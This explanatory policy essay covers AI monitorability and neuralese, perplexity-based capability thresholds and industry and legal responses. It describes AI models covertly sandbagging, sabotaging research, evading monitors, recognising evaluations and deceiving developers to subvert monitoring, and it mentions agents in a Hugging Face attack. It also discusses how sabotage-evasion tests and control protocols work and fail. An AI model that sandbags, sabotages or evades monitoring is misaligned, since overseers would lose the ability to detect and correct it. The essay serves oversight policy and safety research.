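The forum discussion about neuralese begins with a proposal that developers use a model internally only if it can't complete sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it, even when testers have trained it to try. The monitor could use any method the developer uses in practice, including interpretability tools. A developer whose model failed this test could improve its monitoring or undo the change that made the model harder to monitor.

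Assessors could apply this rule without seeing the model's architecture, and it would apply equally to monitorability lost through looping, training or general progress. The result would depend heavily on how hard testers train the model to evade the monitor. Too little training would let a dangerous model pass, but enough training against a particular monitor might make almost any model fail. The proposal is for testers to apply about as much pressure to evade the monitor as the model would realistically face in ordinary training, but that amount is hard to estimate and easy to dispute.

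Critics in the discussion expect the company's incentives to determine the outcome of such disputes. If a finished model fails, the developer can improve its monitor slightly, run the test again and argue that the result is now good enough. The critics also point out that sabotage tests cover only behaviours researchers already know to look for, whereas people reading traces sometimes find problems they didn't expect. One critic prefers to limit the architecture and require developers to publish many kinds of monitorability results. Without a pass mark, a developer has less reason to argue over every result, and researchers can include experimental tests that are too unreliable to justify blocking a model.

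#### Perplexity as a common measure

OpenAI has proposed a way to decide when such requirements should apply. In its *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed common limits on development that companies would not cross until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example was a successor to CoT monitors. His earlier essay *An Alien Mind* (6 September 2026) discusses why monitorability is necessary and hard to preserve.

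The limits would rest on perplexity and other measurements. To calculate perplexity, researchers give a model a text that it didn't see in training and record the probability *p* it assigned to each token that actually came next. They then take the average

log-perplexity = −(1 / N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln p_N)

where *N* is the number of tokens. If a model gave two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the result is (0.69 + 1.39) / 2 = 1.04. Perplexity itself is e^1.04, or about 2.8, which means the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0.

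Pachocki published results for OpenAI's models on the company's own code. The last column below converts them into the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation | 37% |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | Productive use of written reasoning | 40% |
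| Below 0.8 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics | Above 45% |
| About 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | New abilities that nobody can yet name | 50% to 51% |

Small changes in perplexity have accompanied large changes in ability, and Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score. He counts this as part of the case for using perplexity, because ordinary benchmarks test abilities that people have already thought of. Those benchmarks also become useless once models get nearly everything right, while perplexity has remained useful since GPT-2. It also measures progress the same way whether people or AI systems do the research. This matters to Pachocki because he thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, and he expects progress in alignment and monitoring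 to be too slow to keep up.

Models that predict text better also have less need to write out their reasoning, so a limit on perplexity would take effect at about the point where traces are likely to become less useful.

#### Weaknesses of the measure

A model's log-perplexity depends on how it divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte file equally well, and each model's −ln *p* values add up to 200. If one divides the file into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing the total by the number of bytes instead gives 0.2 for both. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggested using a measure of this kind, bits per byte, to compare companies.

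Perplexity also leaves out what a model gains after pretraining, as Pachocki acknowledges. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi observes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, though it came out nearly three years later. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score would thus have missed the whole development of reasoning models up to GPT-5.2. According to Zvi, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph partly results from how the company made its measurements. Zvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI had little held-out data.

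A shared limit would also give a company near it a reason to cheat on the benchmark by making its model look worse, rather than better as is usual. If the test consisted of code, the company could leave most code out of pretraining so that the model scored badly, then teach it to program later. An assessor could detect this by briefly training the base model on similar code and testing it again, or by testing it on several kinds of text. The assessor would need access to the base model, but would not have to publish anything about how the company built it.

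#### OpenAI's proposed first threshold

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made Pachocki's idea a company proposal, according to Anews. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that there should be changing limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Perplexity and other evaluations would define the thresholds. To pass the first, a developer would mainly have to meet monitorability criteria, since models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

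OpenAI wrote that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and that its pause in September had "a real competitive cost". A shared threshold would reduce that disadvantage by requiring rivals to pause at the same point.

The proposal doesn't specify a perplexity figure for the first threshold or a required level of monitorability. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters noted that Pachocki's essay also had not specified what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it.

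Whether Astra would pass depends on these details. It would pass a threshold based on OpenAI's decoy-server test, in which a monitor with access to its actions caught every successful attack. It would fail one based on covert sandbagging, which a trace-only monitor mostly missed. If companies negotiate the tests after seeing their own models' results, each will prefer the tests its own models pass.

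The tests may also become less reliable near the threshold. Pachocki expects models at 0.68 to 0.70 to recognise evaluations more often, and current methods of auditing alignment to work less well. A threshold would be safer if companies had to meet the requirement with some margin, on models still below the threshold.

#### How other developers responded

Microsoft has gone furthest in following OpenAI. Suleyman supported the initiative and reported that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are directly comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer and had OpenAI's permission to use its test data. So companies can compare their models without revealing how they trained them, but most rivals have no such arrangement.

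Researchers at Google DeepMind cautioned that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. This caveat matters less when the score is used to limit capability than when it is used to measure quality, since an inaccurate model can still be dangerous.

According to Zvi, Anthropic has said that it prefers capability evaluations but has not proposed a particular alternative to perplexity. He thinks securities law may prevent the company from publishing its scores before 14 December, because it restricts what companies can disclose just after they list their shares. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made his own proposal on the same day as OpenAI's second one. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, describes his call to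 block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He also announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

The two companies agree that capability thresholds should trigger safety requirements. OpenAI wants monitorability to be the main requirement at the first threshold, whereas Amodei's proposal, as the Associated Press reports it, covers safety and security in general. Under a general requirement, a developer could offset poor monitorability with stronger isolation. That may be reasonable for a model that can't escape its environment, but isolation would do little to reveal whether the model is sabotaging the research it does there.

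### What the law requires

Existing rules address monitoring but set no minimum level of monitorability. The European Union's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning among its examples of emerging safety measures. California's SB 53 requires developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives them to subvert their monitoring. This reporting requirement may work less well for opaque models, since developers can report only the deception they discover.

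The Hugging Face attack, which O'Keefe and Winter describe as a conspiracy, illustrates their argument that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability. In law, conspiracy depends on what people knew and agreed to, and much of the comparable evidence about the agents came from their written reasoning and messages. Without such records, a court deciding whether a developer should have prevented an attack would know less about why it happened.

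US senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman on 9 September to complain about reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing and made Astra "even less auditable" (Blumenthal (2026)). Amodei wants legislation to require risk assessments, government or licensed testing, and evaluators inside AI companies. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi doubts that required risk reports would constrain a company that wanted to game them. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 while keeping a separate policy. A law on monitorability would face the same problem if it let each company choose its own tests.

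### Whether a shared minimum would help

A rule that requires readable traces could keep developers relying on a method that is already failing. They might spend money on compliance instead of interpretability, or reject a design that is safer in other ways. This objection is strong against a rule that requires a specific CoT monitorability score and has no end date, but weaker against proposals that allow other methods to replace CoT monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum's preference on architecture lasts only until interpretability provides similar insight, and the sabotage test lets a developer use any monitoring method that works. An agreement could combine the two by limiting depth until a developer passes the sabotage test using methods that don't depend on the trace. An outside assessor should decide whether the developer has passed, because the developer would benefit greatly from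 passing.

The objection that developers outside the agreement would gain from it is harder to answer. Their gain depends on how much efficiency members give up, which nobody knows. *Policy Options* reports that one author informally asked a small sample of technical safety researchers how much more efficient neuralese would be when AI reaches human-level generality. Their answers varied hugely, with a median of ten times. The same author thinks companies would probably abandon readable reasoning if the advantage were more than about threefold. An outsider with a fifth of the leading member's computing power could do the equivalent of 60% of the leader's work with a threefold advantage, or twice the leader's work with a tenfold one.

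The less an agreement slows its members down, the more time they have before competitors catch up. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If complying with an agreement delayed each new model by six weeks, as Anthropic has delayed its next one, four to nine such delays would use up that lead, provided nothing else changed. Members could use the time to develop better monitoring or persuade others to join. An agreement among American companies is therefore more useful as a temporary measure than as a permanent one.

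The agreement might also make things worse if it later collapsed. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* warns that companies might then rush to put large amounts of computing power into designs they had avoided, causing a sudden jump in capability. Without an agreement, they would have adopted these designs gradually and learned about the dangers from weaker models. To reduce this risk, members could allow research on small models with the forbidden designs, publish what they learn about monitoring them, and require several months' notice before any company leaves.
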